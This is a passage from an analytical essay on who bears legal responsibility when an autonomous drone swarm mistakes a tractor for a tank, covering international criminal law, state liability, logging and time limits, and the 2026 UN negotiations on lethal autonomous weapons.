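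Sparrow's argument fits today's drones poorly because it depends on a machine that acts on reasons of its own. A loitering munition compares camera images with a description of a target, and its mistakes are more like a shell's than a child's. *Mind the Gap* avoids this problem because its argument depends on the absence of human intent, which is just as absent when the machine is simple. The reply about honest mistakes is fair but incomplete. A court can question a soldier about what he saw, and his error is his alone. But a software error is in every copy of the drone, and it may come from small acts of carelessness by a dozen people, none of whom did anything a criminal court would punish.

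Some writers have proposed other ways to fill the gap. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of the job. The public would then know who was responsible, but punishing people for something they could not foresee looks more like scapegoating than justice. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for the serious harm their autonomous weapons do, whether or not anyone committed a crime. This would help the victims more, but states would have to accept a liability that most have so far avoided.

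### One swarm and the wrong vehicle

A Just Security case about scattered tanks, with a few details added, is a good test of command responsibility. A brigade commander sends a swarm of drones against six enemy tanks that scouts saw at a crossroads 20 minutes earlier. The tanks disperse before the drones arrive. Jamming has cut the radio link, so the drones search for single vehicles, and one dives on a crawler tractor and kills a farmer and his two sons.

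Given the elements above, a charge of command responsibility would probably fail unless someone below the commander committed a crime, such as a drone officer who knew the software confused tractors with tanks and launched the swarm anyway. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the commander knew or should have known about the officer's crime.

It is simpler to charge the commander with launching an unlawful attack herself. The result may depend on the court. Under Article 85 of Protocol I, it is a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that this includes recklessness, though not negligence. The Rome Statute normally requires that the accused either meant to cause the result or was aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and ICC judges have read this as excluding recklessness. A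 commander who aimed at tanks and took a known risk with farmers could therefore be convicted under the tribunal's approach and acquitted under the ICC's. National law may punish carelessness as dereliction of duty or negligent killing. (After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the harshest measure anyone is known to have proposed was a reprimand.)

The operator can be liable only for what they had the power to control. Article 57 of Protocol I requires those carrying out an attack to cancel it once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. An operator who saw the tractor on the screen and did not abort the attack would be in serious legal trouble, but in this case the screen was blank.

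Developers are harder still to convict. Under the Rome Statute, someone who aids a crime is guilty only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and a company that sells anti-tank drones intends them to be used against tanks. A civil suit is more promising in principle, but American courts apply a defence that the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. A company that hid a known fault would lose this protection, though courts may still dismiss claims that arise from combat.

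Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. An attack by an army's drone can therefore be attributed to the state without proof of what the commander was thinking. There must still be a violation, so the state may owe nothing if the army took every feasible precaution and the mistake was reasonable.

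Compensation can be hard to get from a foreign state, because states usually have immunity in other countries' courts and international courts need a state's consent to hear a case against it. States sometimes pay without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of Iranians killed in 1988, when a US warship shot down an Iran Air passenger plane that its crew had mistaken for a fighter.

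| Route | Likely result for the swarm | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Fails, because the drone committed no crime | A reckless launch by an officer, and signs of it that the commander ignored |
| Commander's own attack | Probably an acquittal, because she aimed at tanks | A test report or an earlier mistake that she knew about |
| Operator | Fails, because the link was down | A log of a working link and a clear picture of the tractor |
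| Developer | No crime; a civil suit faces high barriers | Proof that the company hid a known fault |
| State | The best prospect, if somebody could have checked the target | Records of which checks were feasible and which the army skipped |

### Logs, warnings and limits

Several of these results depend on records that a loitering munition destroys when it explodes. A useful log would show when a person last confirmed the position of the tanks, when the link failed, which image the drone matched and the software's confidence score for the match. The drone cannot send this log to base while jammed, but it could send copies over a short-range link to other drones in the swarm, and any that returned would bring the record back. The army could at least log the order, the settings and the software version before launch.

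Warnings shift blame from the company that makes a weapon to the commander who uses it. If the manual includes a warning that the software cannot reliably distinguish tanks from tracked farm vehicles, the company has protected itself, and a commander who read the warning has a harder case to answer. After a first mistake, the commander knows it can happen, so she also has a harder case to answer if it happens again. At the ICC, this gives commanders a reason not to read the test reports, since a commander charged over her own attack may be safer if she never read them. An army can remove that excuse by requiring commanders to sign for a one-page summary of the weapon's known errors before launching it.

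Limits on time and area reduce the number of civilians the drones meet in the first place. Suppose that the tanks can drive at speed v in any direction and that a person last saw them t hours ago. They can then be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². If there are d civilian tracked vehicles per square kilometre and the software takes each one for a tank with probability p, then for a swarm that searches the whole circle

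chance of at least one mistake ≈ 1 − e^(−p·d·π·(vt)²)

Suppose the speed is 30 km/h, there is one tractor for every 5 square kilometres and the error rate is 1% (all invented figures). Twenty minutes after the last sighting, the circle has a radius of 10 kilometres and contains about 63 tractors, so the chance of a mistake is 47%. It is 15% after ten minutes and 2.5% after four. The risk grows quickly because the circle's area increases with the square of the time.

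The commander could therefore send a scout drone to find the tanks again just before the swarm arrives, and forbid any attack more than four minutes after that sighting. Some tanks would escape, but she could show a court that she had taken a precaution. A commander who let the drones search 314 square kilometres of farmland would have to explain why she thought that acceptable. If a scout drone was available and she didn't send it, the families would have a much better claim against the state.

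### What the UN draft would require

The UN talks on such rules are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years and adopted "elements of an instrument" on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group deliberately left open whether the instrument would be binding.

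The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The chair later explained the revised definition in a session for which the United Nations published an automatic transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It treats separately a "specific group of targets", which he explained as a group that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A machine that chooses within a category of targets falls under the definition.

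The swarm would almost certainly fall under it too. Its operators named six particular tanks, but the drones could pick out any tank once the formation broke up. Under the US directive, the drones could still count as semi-autonomous if policy required an operator to choose each target.

The most detailed public guide to human control is the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which goes through the draft of July 2026. Paragraph 32 of that draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control and lists four measures for achieving this, which makes it more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Other paragraphs require that weapons be tested in realistic and varied surroundings and that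 their operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability would help investigators most, because it would oblige the army to keep something like the logs described above.

According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, the December 2025 draft that the experts discussed in March 2026 stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". That rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't determine which person in the chain should answer for the tractor. In den Bosch acknowledged in March that states disagree about this. ThePrint reported that some states want new rules to close what they see as accountability gaps in the law of war, which places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

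The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. In its example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time a drone strikes. The second rule would protect the bus, but it would not have saved the farmer, because the drone in his case was searching for tanks and misidentified its target as one.

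The text the experts adopted is weaker than some of them had hoped. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, so the July wording may have changed. The chair confirmed that the adopted version still requires human judgement and control and includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

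States also interpret the text differently. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 comes from, stated for the record that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also regards the clauses that use "must" as restating each state's existing duties, and it is not bound by Protocol I. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that each state should choose its own forms of control.

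### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty was broad before the decisive meeting. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text, according to a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026). In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed talks on a binding instrument.

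The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiations, with a compromise instead of the proposal. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

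Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The move from a mandate to formulate elements to one to write an instrument is real progress in a body that needs the agreement of 128 states. But the states that opposed a binding treaty in November can block one in 2028 as well. In the meantime, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

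A binding protocol might not settle who is to blame for the tractor either. The convention's 1996 amended protocol on mines requires states to punish people who break its rules and "wilfully" kill or seriously injure civilians. If negotiators copied that clause, it would cover a commander who deliberately sent the swarm against farmers. A merely careless commander would probably escape punishment again, unless the new protocol also made it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon without the required checks.
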